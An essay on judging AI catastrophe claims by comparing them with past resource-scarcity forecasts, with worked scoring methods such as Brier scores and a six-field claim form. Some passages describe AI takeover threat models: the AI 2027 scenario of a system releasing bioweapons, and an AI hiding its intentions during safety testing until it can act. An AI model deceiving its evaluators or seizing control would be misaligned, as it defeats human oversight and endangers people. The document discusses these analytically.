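# What resource-scarcity forecasts teach about judging AI catastrophe claims

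## The resource debate and the AI catastrophe debate

The resource debate is a dispute over whether a growing human population, consuming more each year, will run short of food, energy and materials. It began at the end of the eighteenth century and was most intense from the late 1960s to the early 1980s. Resource pessimists forecast that population or consumption would outrun supplies, with disastrous results. Their opponents, the cornucopians, forecast that human invention would keep resources plentiful despite growth. Enough time has passed to check many of both sides' forecasts.

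The AI catastrophe debate is younger, and nobody can yet check its central forecasts. It concerns whether advanced AI will kill very large numbers of people, permanently take control away from humanity, or end the species. People who doubt such warnings often bring up the resource pessimists, who also had scientific credentials and steep curves to point to, but predicted famines that did not happen. How much the older record tells us about the newer claims depends on what people in each debate asserted.

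### From Malthus to Simon

The English economist Thomas Malthus gave the pessimists' argument its classic form in his 1798 *Essay on Population*. He assumed that people need food and that their sexual drive will stay roughly as it is. He argued that unchecked population grows geometrically (1, 2, 4, 8, 16), while the food supply grows only arithmetically (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). Something must therefore hold population down to what the food supply allows, and Malthus thought it was misery or vice. He described a cycle. When food that used to feed seven million people has to feed eight million, wages fall, food prices rise and poor couples put off marriage. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to plough new land and improve the old, the food supply catches up, more couples marry, and the shortage returns.

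Malthus set no date for catastrophe. He allowed that food production might increase forever, but claimed that population would always press against it. *Remembering Paul Ehrlich* (Kovarik, 2026) recounts how new crops and farming methods forestalled the catastrophe in the nineteenth century. "Malthusian" became a word for excessive gloom.

Paul Ehrlich (1932–2026) took the argument to a mass audience and gave it a deadline. He was a Stanford biologist who worked mainly on butterflies, and in 1964 he and Peter Raven introduced the idea of co-evolution, in which interacting species drive each other's evolution. Ehrlich and his wife, Anne, who was not credited as co-author, wrote *The Population Bomb* (1968) in "three weeks of evenings", according to Stanford Magazine. The book sold three million copies and made him a regular guest on American television.

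Ehrlich (1968) forecast on the opening page of *The Population Bomb* that famines would strike in the 1970s and that no emergency programme could prevent them. His remedy was population control, "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail". By his figures, the time the human population took to double had fallen from about a million years to a thousand, then to 200, 80 and finally 37. If it went on doubling every 37 years for nine centuries, he calculated, there would be some sixty million billion people, or about a hundred for every square yard of the planet. He called that assumption absurd and used it to argue that growth must stop at some point. The arithmetic does establish this, but his claims that growth would stop through famine, and within ten years, needed separate evidence about harvests and birth rates.

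In 1972 Donella Meadows and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *The Limits to Growth*, a report for a think tank called the Club of Rome. They used a computer model of the world, later known as World3, to study population, industrialisation, malnutrition, resource depletion and environmental damage together. They concluded that if present growth trends continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and the most probable result would be a rather sudden fall in population and industrial capacity. They also concluded that people could change the trends. The forecast of collapse was therefore conditional, and it hasn't failed if the trends change and no collapse follows.

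Meadows and her colleagues also gave the debate its best-known picture of exponential growth, which is growth by a constant percentage in each period. In their example, a water lily doubles in size every day and will cover a pond in thirty days. It covers only about 3 per cent of the pond on the twenty-fifth day and half on the twenty-ninth, so someone who waits for visible trouble has almost no time left to act. They added a rule of thumb that dividing 70 by the percentage growth rate gives the doubling time, which is 33 years at 2.1 per cent a year, their figure for world population growth in 1970. *The Limits to Growth* has sold more than ten million copies in 28 languages, by Dartmouth Library's count.

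Julian Simon (1932–1998), the leading cornucopian, started out closer to the other camp. He was an economist with a background in marketing, and in the 1960s he studied ways to promote birth control. He changed his mind after reading economists who found no sign in the historical data that population growth held back economic growth. His main statement of the case was *The Ultimate Resource* (1981). *Julian Simon's 'The Ultimate Resource' (1981) Speaks to Us Today* (Bradley, 2014) collects its central passages.

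Simon based his argument on how people respond to shortage, not on a belief that nature is limitlessly bountiful. Nobody knows how much of a material the earth holds, because people look for it only as they need it. When a shortage threatens, costs rise, which leads people to look for new deposits, better methods and replacements. Simon claimed not only that people adapt, but that after a period of adjustment these responses "leave us better off than before the problem arose". He called people the ultimate resource because they do the inventing. He also argued, in Econlib's summary, that food supplies had grown at least as fast as population.

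Both sides extrapolated from past trends. The pessimists projected continued growth in population and consumption, while Simon concluded that the long decline in scarcity would probably continue. In 1980 he and Ehrlich bet on the prices of five metals, and ten years later Ehrlich lost and paid him.

### The argument over Ehrlich's record

World population kept growing through the 1970s and 1980s without the famines Ehrlich had forecast. Kovarik gives most of the credit to the Green Revolution, a campaign by governments and research institutes to bring high-yield wheat and rice, pesticides and farm machinery to poorer countries. Ehrlich did not accept that events had refuted him. In 2009, with climate change and toxic pollution in mind, he called *The Population Bomb* "way too optimistic". In a passage reproduced by the Environment & Society Portal, he and Anne Ehrlich wrote that the book,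 despite its flaws, was still useful for understanding the food and energy problems of the day.

Paul Ehrlich's death on 13 March 2026, which the Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences announced in *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026), reopened the argument. *Nature* honoured him as a scientist in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary* (2026) but held that his overemphasis on population growth had influenced oppressive policies. The *New York Times* reported that his predictions had been "premature", and the *Washington Examiner* answered in *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* that most of them were plainly wrong. His famine forecasts are better described as wrong than premature, because they named a decade and later famines could not make them correct.

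On 18 November the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published a tribute that put "failed predictions" in quotation marks. Two weeks later Demsas (2026) attacked the tribute in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, pointing out that the Indian government sterilised more than eight million people in 1976 and 1977 under the kind of policy Ehrlich had urged. Her complaint matters for any later warning because it concerns what people do because of a forecast, as well as whether the forecast comes true.

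### What AI catastrophe claims assert

An AI catastrophe claim holds that AI will, or with a stated probability may, cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Such claims run together misuse, loss of control and extinction, which are worth keeping apart. In misuse, people use AI to do harm, as when a terrorist group uses a model to help design a pathogen. In loss of control, AI systems pursue aims that nobody intended, and people can no longer correct them or switch them off. Extinction is an outcome that either might lead to, though either might also stop well short of it.

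*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, includes an example of loss of control that ends in human extinction. A scenario describes a possible future, which its writers need not think is the most likely one. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes the passage in which an AI system, with no human villain involved, releases biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and drones then hunt down the survivors. In a milder version of the same story, the machines keep people alive but in charge of nothing. Evidence that a chatbot can help an amateur with laboratory work is relevant to misuse, but has little relevance to whether AI systems would ever turn on their makers.

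The claims also differ greatly in confidence. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced that he had left Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by ...". *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (Welch, 2026) reported that current Anthropic staff agreed with him. Coxon was describing what other people believe, and he wrote that AI "could" kill us all without giving a probability.

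Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, according to *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Ball, 2026). The next day Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that estimate "not unreasonable" on British television. Hubinger's estimate covers the years to 2036, several years beyond Coxon's, but news coverage tended to treat the two statements as one.

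Other writers go much higher or lower. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title expresses almost no doubt that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than any human. The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, has put the probability of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three, without giving a date. At the low end, the forum post *The Basic Argument for AI Safety* bases its case for precaution on a 1 per cent chance that, within a decade, people develop a technology they can't be confident humanity would survive. A 1 per cent chance of extinction would be a larger claim.

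Some critics flatly reject the catastrophe claims. Ball, a science writer, argued in October 2026 that the real counter-argument concerns how the claims are framed, and that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations are beyond ordinary understanding. This is a good reason not to take the industry's word, but it doesn't settle whether the danger exists, since people can profit from a true story. That autumn, Alexander invited the psychologist Steven Pinker, a long-standing sceptic, to debate the matter in public with money at stake. Pinker declined, saying that competitive debates are a poor way to find the truth.

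### Four terms for reading a forecast

Hubinger's 10 per cent is a **probability forecast**, a number from 0 to 100 per cent for how likely a stated event is. A single outcome rarely shows whether such a forecast was right. If humanity is still here in 2036, that will disprove a forecast of certain extinction by then, but not a forecast of 10 per cent, which already treated survival as the likely outcome.

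One can check a forecaster's **calibration**, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If about one in ten of the events to which a forecaster gave 10 per cent occurred, the forecaster is well calibrated at that level. This check requires many forecasts with known outcomes. No such set exists for extinction, so a forecaster's record on other questions has to be used instead.

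A **base rate** is how often something has happened in a set of similar past cases. If it rained on six of the last thirty days, the base rate of rain is 20 per cent, which is a sensible starting estimate for tomorrow. Choosing the set is the hard part. Someone who counts Coxon's warning among dated predictions of doom will start near zero, while someone who counts advanced AI among cases where a more capable species met a less capable one will start much higher. They can't settle which set is right by calculating the base rates.

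A **tail risk** is a low-probability outcome whose harm is large enough to dominate a decision. A 1 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people gives an expected toll (probability times harm) of 80 million deaths. A disaster certain to kill one million people has a lower expected toll. People who think a catastrophe is unlikely may therefore still want to act against it. Critics worry that the same reasoning could justify almost anything if the imagined harm is big enough.

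### Why people compare the two debates

In September 2026, three days after Coxon's post, the Issues & Insights editorial *The Doomsday Cult Finds Its Latest Boogeyman* (2026) compared his warning to one of Ehrlich's from 1970 and concluded that readers had heard it all before. In November, Ben Recht, who teaches a graduate seminar on forecasting, made the case more carefully in *The Doom Franchise* (2026). He sees the same pattern in *The Population Bomb*, *The Limits to Growth* and the AI forecasts: a quantity grows exponentially, a model or chart lends the projection scientific authority, and disaster follows if the growth continues.

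Both debates involve forecasts that look from a few years to a century ahead, too far for people to learn much from quick feedback. In both, experts who issue warnings disagree with optimists who trust invention. But Ehrlich was a butterfly specialist forecasting harvests, whereas Coxon and Hubinger worked on the systems they warn about. Recht treats this closeness as a weakness of the AI forecasts. He argues that they draw on conversations with engineers and speeches by executives, and so describe what the companies are spending trillions of dollars to build. If he is right, a successful forecast of AI capability may reflect companies carrying out their plans, and it gives little support to the forecast of disaster attached to it.

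Simon relied on invention to cure scarcity, but in the AI debate invention produces the hazard, and optimists have to hope that it also produces the protection in time. A critic of the resource pessimists could open *The Limits to Growth* and go through its assumptions one by one, but Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the AI safety community has no single text or standard argument for a critic to answer.

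The comparison may not hold for forecasts of human extinction, because nobody would survive to record that one was correct. If the famines Ehrlich forecast for the 1970s had happened, demographers would have counted the dead and he would have been proved right. Anyone who looks back over past extinction warnings will find that all of them failed, even if the danger was considerable each time. That record of failure is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Smaller disasters on the way to extinction would leave witnesses, so the record of forecasts about those counts in the ordinary way.

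The danger of losing control of AI also has no market price. When copper runs short, its price rises, and anyone can look it up. In the resource debate, that price served as an indicator, a measurable quantity that stands in for the outcome people care about. In Simon's account, it also encouraged a remedy by rewarding people who found more copper or a way to do without it. Anyone who expects society to correct the AI problem in time has to explain what would measure the danger and reward people for reducing it.

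Finally, an AI system may act to mislead the people assessing it, whereas a copper deposit does not change when geologists survey it. In the *AI 2027* story, the system waits until its makers believe they have made it safe, then moves against them. The story does not show that real systems will behave this way. But if one did, its makers would see good behaviour in testing until testing no longer mattered.

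## Writing down the claim so that it can be checked

A short form with six fields is enough to record most warnings. Entering Coxon's and Hubinger's warnings in the same form would have shown at once that they were different claims.

The event is what the forecaster expects to happen, described precisely enough that people who disagree about everything else would agree on whether it happened. The date is the deadline, and the probability is a number or a range. The condition is anything that has to be true first, such as continued population growth or no change in policy. The mechanism is the chain of causes that leads to the event. The last field lists what would count against the claim. The forecaster should fill it in before the results arrive, because almost anyone can explain away a failed forecast afterwards.

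The form should include the mechanism because a forecast can come true by luck, and because most mechanisms have early steps that people can look for before the deadline. If the forecaster didn't give the information for a field, the entry should be "not stated", because a reader who fills in a guess will end up scoring the guess instead of the forecast.

### What different statements commit their makers to

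Someone who makes a prediction says that an event will happen by a certain date, with or without a probability. Ehrlich predicted famine in the 1970s and attached no condition that could later excuse the forecast if it failed.

*The Limits to Growth* and *AI 2027* both contain scenarios, which describe how events could unfold without predicting that they will. A scenario isn't wrong just because events went differently, but readers can still check whether each step could plausibly follow from the one before. If the writers give a scenario a probability or call it the most likely, they are also making a prediction and should be judged on it.

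A conditional forecast has the form "if A, then B". The forecaster is accountable for B only if A happens. If A never happens, the forecast as a whole is untested, although parts of it may have been tested.

A statement that something "could happen", such as Coxon's, commits its maker to almost nothing, because it is false only if the event is impossible, and no number of years without the event would show that. It can still be worth saying to people who had assumed the event was impossible. For anyone else, the useful reply is to ask how likely the event is and by what date.

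People often change how they classify a claim partway through an argument. A writer may let readers treat a scenario as a prediction while it attracts attention, then call it only a scenario once its dates have passed. Critics may instead treat a conditional forecast as an unconditional prediction that failed, as they often have with a famous warning about wheat.

### Crookes and the wheat shortage of 1931

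In September 1898 the chemist William Crookes, in *Address of the President before the British Association*, warned that England and other wheat-eating nations "stand in deadly peril of not having enough to eat". He argued mostly from arithmetic. He counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", people whose staple was wheat, up from 371 million in 1871. Each needed about 4.5 bushels a year, including seed. Farmers grew wheat on about 163 million acres, with an average yield of 12.7 bushels an acre. After reviewing the wheat-growing countries one by one, he concluded that they could add at most about 100 million acres.

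At the same yield, 263 million acres would produce about 3,340 million bushels. Crookes expected another 230 million bread-eaters by 1931, which would raise demand to roughly that amount. The number of bread-eaters would keep growing after that, but there would be no more land to plant.

Higher yields would prevent the shortage, but wheat needs nitrogen to produce them. Air is mostly nitrogen, but plants can use it only when it is "fixed" in compounds such as ammonia or nitrate. On a test field at Rothamsted in England, wheat averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over thirteen years without manure and 36.4 over thirteen years with nitrate and other minerals. Raising the world average to 20 bushels would meet the expected demand without more land, but it would take 12 million extra tons of nitrate a year. Crookes estimated that the deposits in Chile, the only large natural source, would last no more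 than four years at that rate.

Chemists would therefore have to fix nitrogen from the air, and Crookes expected them to do it "before we are in the grip of actual dearth". He calculated that burning nitrogen in air with electricity from Niagara Falls would produce nitrate at £5 a ton, compared with £7 10s for Chilean nitrate.

His warning fits the six fields like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
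| Event | Wheat supply falls short of what the bread-eating peoples need |
| Date | From about 1931 |
| Probability | Not stated as a number; he called the general direction "obvious enough" |
| Condition | Population grows as before, yields stay near 12.7 bushels an acre, and nobody fixes nitrogen on a large scale |
| Mechanism | Farmers run out of new wheat land, and natural nitrate is too scarce to raise yields for long |
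| What would count against it | Not stated, though he invited his audience to judge his forecasts in thirty years; plentiful wheat after 1931 with the condition met would do |

Chemists accomplished the task Crookes had identified, but with a different technique from the one he had in mind. According to Smil (1999), the German chemist Fritz Haber showed two visitors from the chemical company BASF a working ammonia apparatus in July 1909, and Carl Bosch turned it into an industrial process that began commercial production on 9 September 1913. Their method combines nitrogen with hydrogen under high pressure.

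The shortage did not arrive either. The Food Research Institute's *The World Wheat Situation, 1930-31* (December 1931) reported record stocks and, in most countries, the lowest wheat prices since 1894.

Crookes forecast a wheat shortage only if nobody fixed nitrogen, and he also forecast that somebody would, so the lack of a famine doesn't prove him wrong. The Spectator was already misreading him on 10 September 1898, when it told readers that he "assures us" of a terrible wheat famine in thirty years or so. *The Wheat Problem*, a review of the book he based on his speech, was more careful and included both his condition about population growth and his appeal to chemistry.

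The Food Research Institute traced most of the growth in wheat production during the 1920s to larger acreage, so the record also doesn't show that Haber and Bosch prevented a famine in 1931. *Food from Air*, a 1930 newspaper article, had already credited nitrogen with making the world safe. New machinery had made wheat cheaper to grow, particularly on fairly dry land. Yields outside Russia averaged about 15 bushels an acre, far below the 20 that Crookes had wanted from fertiliser. His starting figure of 12.7 was a world average, and Russian yields were very low, so the true improvement was probably smaller than the rise from 12.7 to 15 suggests.

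Crookes attached no condition about nitrogen to some of his secondary forecasts, and these failed. He expected wheat to become permanently more expensive before long. He also thought it "almost certain" that within a generation the United States would eat all its own wheat and have to import more, yet in 1931 American wheat stores were overflowing. In 1932 Joseph Davis, an economist at the Food Research Institute, reviewed the whole argument to learn why the forecast had been "so wrong", in the words of *In Memoriam Joseph Stancliffe Davis* (1975). He concluded that the main obstacles to rising living standards were political and social, rather than natural limits.

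The dependence on nitrogen that Crookes described did come, but decades after his date. Smil estimated in 1999 that almost two-fifths of the world's people would not be alive without synthetic ammonia. Erisman (2008), in *How a century of ammonia synthesis changed the world*, estimated that it fed 44 per cent of people in 2000 and 48 per cent in 2008. These figures depend on a guess about what farmers would have done without it, and Erisman's calculation assumes that other improvements raised productivity by only 20 per cent between 1950 and 2000. Our World in Data's *How many people does synthetic fertilizer feed?* (2017) finds the obvious alternatives too small. Beans and other legumes fix their own nitrogen but yielded less than half as much as cereals in the late nineteenth century, and manure only returns nitrogen that was already in the system.

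Crookes was right that chemists would fix nitrogen and that a much larger population would come to need it, but he was wrong about prices and American exports, and his date was probably too early. His main prediction was conditional, and it was never tested in 1931 because one of its conditions had failed in 1913.

### Separating bad inputs from a bad model

The conditions a forecast depends on are often only partly met. Suppose a forecaster assumes that an input will grow by a certain amount, but it grows by less and the result is lower than forecast. The reasoning that connects the input to the result may still be sound.

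Climate projections show how to tell the two apart. The economist Ross McKitrick (2020) describes such a projection as having two factors. One is forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the planet's energy balance, measured in watts per square metre. The other is climate sensitivity, which is how much the climate warms for a given amount of forcing. Future forcing depends on how much people emit, and the emission forecasts come from outside the climate model.

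Hausfather, Drake and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, tested 17 projections, the oldest from 1970. Some came from the same model run with different assumptions. They compared each projection with observed temperatures from its publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. They called a projection consistent with observations if the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the two included zero. On temperature alone, 10 of the 17 were consistent, four projected too much warming and three projected too little.

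Next they adjusted for forcing, using the formula

implied sensitivity = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in forcing)

where 3.7 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Suppose a modeller projected 0.9 degrees of warming from 1.5 watts of extra forcing, and the world then warmed by 0.6 degrees with 1.0 watt. The temperature forecast was half as high again as it should have been. But both ratios are 0.6, so both sensitivities are about 2.2 degrees, and the whole error lies in the assumed forcing. After this adjustment, 14 of the 17 projections passed.

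Adjusting a forecast's score after the fact can also count against the forecaster. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection passed on temperature but failed on sensitivity. His model was too sensitive to forcing, but he had left out every influence except carbon dioxide. The two errors roughly cancelled, and only the adjusted score revealed them.

Hausfather and colleagues could make the adjustment fairly because the modellers had published their assumed inputs in advance, and because scientists could estimate the real forcing without using the temperature record they were trying to explain. The adjustment works badly when real and assumed forcing differ drastically, as they did in a 1988 scenario that held forcing roughly constant after 2000. The unadjusted score is still useful to anyone who had to plan for the actual temperature.

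A forecaster who predicts that AI systems will reach some ability by 2030 because companies will keep multiplying their computing power should write down how much computing power they expect companies to use. If the ability then fails to appear, others can check whether companies used less computing power than predicted or whether it achieved less than expected. A prediction that the ability will lead to catastrophe is harder to score, because nobody has measured how much harm follows from a given increase in ability.

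### When the warning prevented the disaster

People whose warnings did not come true often say that the warnings worked, and sometimes they are right. In 1974, chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would release chlorine high in the atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production, and later agreed to end it.

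The defence is strong here because it rests on measurements rather than on the absence of disaster. The ozone layer was already being damaged, and instruments flown into the ozone hole measured less ozone where there was more reactive chlorine. After production of ozone-depleting chemicals fell, chlorine in the atmosphere began to fall too.

The Y2K bug is more disputed. Programmers had saved memory by storing years as two digits, so some computers would read 2000 as 1900. Firms and governments spent large sums on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with only minor failures. Defenders of the effort say programmers had found and fixed real faults for over a decade, and a United Nations centre helped countries share what worked. Sceptics answer that countries such as Italy and South Korea, which had done much less, also had little trouble. Those countries may have benefited from software that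 suppliers elsewhere had already repaired. The repairs probably prevented many failures, but it doesn't follow that they prevented the general collapse some people had forecast.

A forecaster can fairly claim that preventive action averted the disaster only if the condition field named that action beforehand and people then took it on a scale that could have prevented the disaster. There should also be separate evidence of the danger, such as early damage or harm in places that took no precautions. Ehrlich can't defend his forecast by saying the Green Revolution averted the famines, because he had written that no emergency programme could prevent them.

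Even when a remedy succeeds, the warning may have contributed little to it. Haber said in his Nobel lecture that his main motive was the growing demand for food, and Erisman adds that Haber also wanted to supply explosives. Neither motive shows that he was responding to Crookes's warning.

The defence that a warning prevented the disaster makes a claim untestable if its proponent would use it after any quiet period, whatever people had done. Suppose an AI company withholds a model as too dangerous and nothing bad happens. We would expect that result whether or not the model was dangerous. If a rival then releases a comparable model without the same safeguards, the outcome is evidence about the danger, provided someone wrote down beforehand what harm to expect and how soon.

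### What counts as the event in an AI forecast

AI forecasts often go wrong in how they define the event they predict. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organisation RAND, reviews forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI is, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do, but the review lists eight definitions in use. One requires AI to do most economically valuable work, another to automate AI research, and another to change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

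The choice of definition can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for a 50 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence" was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues describe high-level machine intelligence both as machines that outperform people at every task and as systems that match a typical person in most professions. Machines could meet the second description long before the first.

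People also confuse a system existing with companies using it widely, or with society changing as a result. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be correct. Prediction markets must define a narrow, verifiable event before anyone can bet, and according to the review, this probably makes their dates earlier than those in surveys with broader definitions.

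Better definitions won't end the dispute. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training and the same data reach very different conclusions even when they use the same terms. They also recommend conditional questions, since an official can't tell from a 20 per cent chance of some event whether a particular policy would change it.

### Three AI claims in six fields

The title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, a bare "10 per cent chance of doom" and the reassurance that "AI will be safe" look like this when nobody fills in the gaps for them:

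| Field | "If anyone builds it, everyone dies" | "10 per cent chance of doom" | "AI will be safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Every human dies | "Doom", undefined | No serious harm, undefined |
| Date | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Probability | Near certainty, given the condition | 10 per cent | Near certainty implied |
| Condition | Someone builds superintelligence | Not stated | Not stated |
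| Mechanism | In the book, not in the title | Not stated | Not stated |
| What would count against it | People survive superintelligence, for a period not stated | Not stated | Serious harm, once someone defines it |

The book's title states a clear event and an explicit condition, so it is easier to check than its reputation among critics suggests. The book also narrows the condition to superintelligence built with something like present methods. But the title doesn't specify how to tell when somebody has met the condition, or how long the deaths may take. AI systems are brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so people could argue for years about whether a given system qualifies.

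A checkable version of the claim might be that if anyone uses present methods to build AI that matches or beats the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that everyone will be dead within ten years. The description of the AI follows one of the stricter definitions in the RAND review. The 95 per cent and the ten years are placeholders, and only Soares and Yudkowsky can say which numbers they would accept. They would also need to name evidence that could emerge before anyone builds such a system and count against the claim. One candidate is a series of experiments in which AI systems keep to their intended goals more reliably as they become more capable, including when they could depart from those goals unobserved.

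A "10 per cent chance of doom" sounds exact, but it doesn't specify the event or the period. Doom might mean extinction, or it might mean that people survive without control of the world. Without a period, the number could describe very different levels of danger. If the danger is the same every year, 10 per cent over a decade is about 1 per cent a year, while 10 per cent over a century is about 0.1 per cent a year. Hubinger's estimate at least specifies the end of humanity within ten years.

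The missing condition matters just as much. If superintelligence is the only route to doom, the overall chance of doom is the chance that someone builds it multiplied by the chance of doom once it exists. One person may be sure that a company will build it by 2040 but put the chance of doom afterwards at 10 per cent. Another may fully accept the book's claim that building it would lead to doom, but see only a 10 per cent chance that anyone builds it by then. Both put the overall chance at 10 per cent, but the first should care most about making the system safe, and the second about keeping it unlikely that anyone builds it.

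People usually don't question "AI will be safe" in this way because it doesn't sound like a claim, but anyone who says it should provide the same six entries. A usable version might give a 95 per cent probability that, before the end of 2036, no AI system will cause an incident that kills more than a thousand people, whether by its own actions or by helping someone. Including deliberate misuse stops anyone from explaining away a disaster afterwards by blaming the people who misused the system.

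The condition and mechanism need the most care. Some people expect AI to be safe because the systems will never be capable enough to do great harm. A system that was capable enough would be evidence against this view even if it harmed nobody. Others expect engineers to find and fix the dangers in time. This is close to what Crookes expected of chemists, and it is compatible with a warning of catastrophe if the engineers don't do the work. It can be checked only if the people who hold this view say which problems the engineers must solve, and by when.

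## Scoring the records of pessimists and optimists

One forecast is little evidence of how good a forecaster is. Judging the person takes a list of forecasts, and the choice of list can determine the verdict. A critic of Ehrlich can quote his 1971 remark that England might not exist in 2000, while an admirer can quote his early concern about carbon dioxide. Reason's *Population Doomster and False Prophet of Ecological Apocalypse Paul Ehrlich Has Died* (2026), a hostile obituary, described him as "never right but never in doubt".

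The remedy is to choose which claims to score before looking at the outcomes. One rule might be to include every dated claim in a book's opening chapter or summary, including claims that came true and claims nobody remembers. Scorers can't be completely blind to the outcomes of forecasts this old, because some of the forecasts are famous only for having failed. But a fixed rule at least stops scorers from adding or dropping claims partway through. Claims that would almost certainly come true or fail together should count as one. For example, Ehrlich forecast both mass starvation and a rising world death rate, but the death rate would almost certainly have risen if mass starvation had occurred.

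It also helps to record how a forecast missed. An **event** miss means the predicted event has not happened. A **timing** miss means it happened on a different date. A **mechanism** miss means it happened at least partly through causes the forecaster did not expect. People who defend a failed forecast often call it premature, so a miss should count as an event miss until the event occurs.

### The Brier score

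When a forecast includes a probability, the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (f − x)²

The score for a forecast is (f − x)², where f is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If a famine does not come, someone who gave it a 90 per cent chance scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, and someone who gave it 10 per cent scores (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01. If the famine does come, the two people swap scores. A forecaster who answers 50 per cent to everything scores 0.25 every time.

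Squaring the gap rewards forecasters for reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 per cent chance can expect to score 0.21 by saying so. Claiming 100 per cent to sound decisive would bring an expected score of 0.30, which is worse, because each of the three failures in ten scores a full point.

A score also needs a baseline. According to Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, forecasters can collect correct forecasts by making only easy ones, such as that world population will be above five billion in ten years. We can check for this by scoring a simple rule on the same questions. The rule might assume that nothing will change, or that the recent trend will continue.

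### Putting numbers on words

Most of the famous resource forecasts came without probabilities. Open Philanthropy found that people making other long-range forecasts also tend to write "possibly" or "likely", or don't indicate likelihood at all. Words like these can stand for very different probabilities. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs invasion had a "fair chance" of success. The man who wrote the phrase later said he meant odds of three to one against.

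A scorer can't know what number a forecaster had in mind, but can try several and see whether the verdict changes:

| Assumed probability | Score if the event happened | Score if it did not |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people "are going to starve to death" in the 1970s. Nobody would read that as a probability of 50 per cent or less, and any higher probability scores worse than a coin toss because the prediction was wrong.

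He did give odds once, in 1971, when he said he would take even money that England would not exist in 2000. That forecast scores 0.25, which is better than 0.81. But most people would have assumed that England would still exist 29 years later, and anyone who gave its disappearance a 1 per cent chance would have scored 0.0001.

### Jevons on coal

The English economist William Stanley Jevons calculated in *The Coal Question* (1865) that if British coal consumption kept growing at 3.5 per cent a year, it would rise from about 84 million tons in 1861 to 467 million in 1911 and 2,607 million in 1961. He used these figures to show that such growth was impossible, though critics sometimes treat them as predictions. He forecast that growth would slow within a century as miners dug deeper and coal became more expensive, and that Britain would lose its industrial lead to countries with cheaper coal,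 especially the United States.

Jevons correctly forecast that growth in British coal output would slow. Output was about 272 million tons in 1911 and peaked at 287 million in 1913. By then the United States had overtaken Britain as an industrial power, as he had also forecast. But he got much of the mechanism wrong. He thought petroleum too scarce to replace coal, and in the twentieth century British ships, homes and power stations switched to oil and gas. When Britain's last deep coal mine closed in 2015, a great deal of coal was still underground.

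### The Paddocks and Ehrlich on famine

William Paddock, an agronomist, and his brother Paul, a retired diplomat, predicted in *Famine 1975!* (1967) that famine would strike much of the poor world by the mid-1970s. They urged the United States to ration its food aid by triage, sending none to countries they considered past saving, including India and Egypt. Ehrlich endorsed the scheme and wrote that India "couldn't possibly feed two hundred million more people by 1980".

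Famines struck Bangladesh, Ethiopia, the Sahel, Cambodia and other places in the 1970s. Estimates for the decade usually total a few million deaths, with wide margins. For Bangladesh in 1974 alone, they range from an official count of about 26,000 to 1.5 million. But even a high total for the decade is a few per cent of the "hundreds of millions" that Ehrlich forecast. India's population later doubled, while its people ate more calories per head.

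The famines that did occur also fit poorly with the forecast mechanism of population outgrowing the harvest. The economist Amartya Sen found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Floods had put farm labourers out of work, and they could no longer afford to eat. In Cambodia, the Khmer Rouge government's policies brought on the famine.

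Ehrlich had added that nothing could prevent a substantial increase in the world death rate. By Reason's figures, that rate fell from 12 per 1,000 people in 1968 to 8 in 2023, and the share of undernourished people in developing countries fell from 37 per cent in 1969–71 to 8.2 per cent in 2024. Both end dates are long after his deadline, but the death rate was already falling in the 1970s. Demsas, who is otherwise largely critical of Ehrlich, credits him with being remarkably specific, and his forecasts can be scored only because they were.

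His environmental concerns have held up better than his forecasts. On the first Earth Day, in 1970, he said that all important animal life in the sea would be extinct in ten years. That did not happen, but overfishing was a real problem and grew worse. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that the share of fish stocks fished beyond sustainable limits has risen from 10 per cent in 1974 to more than a third.

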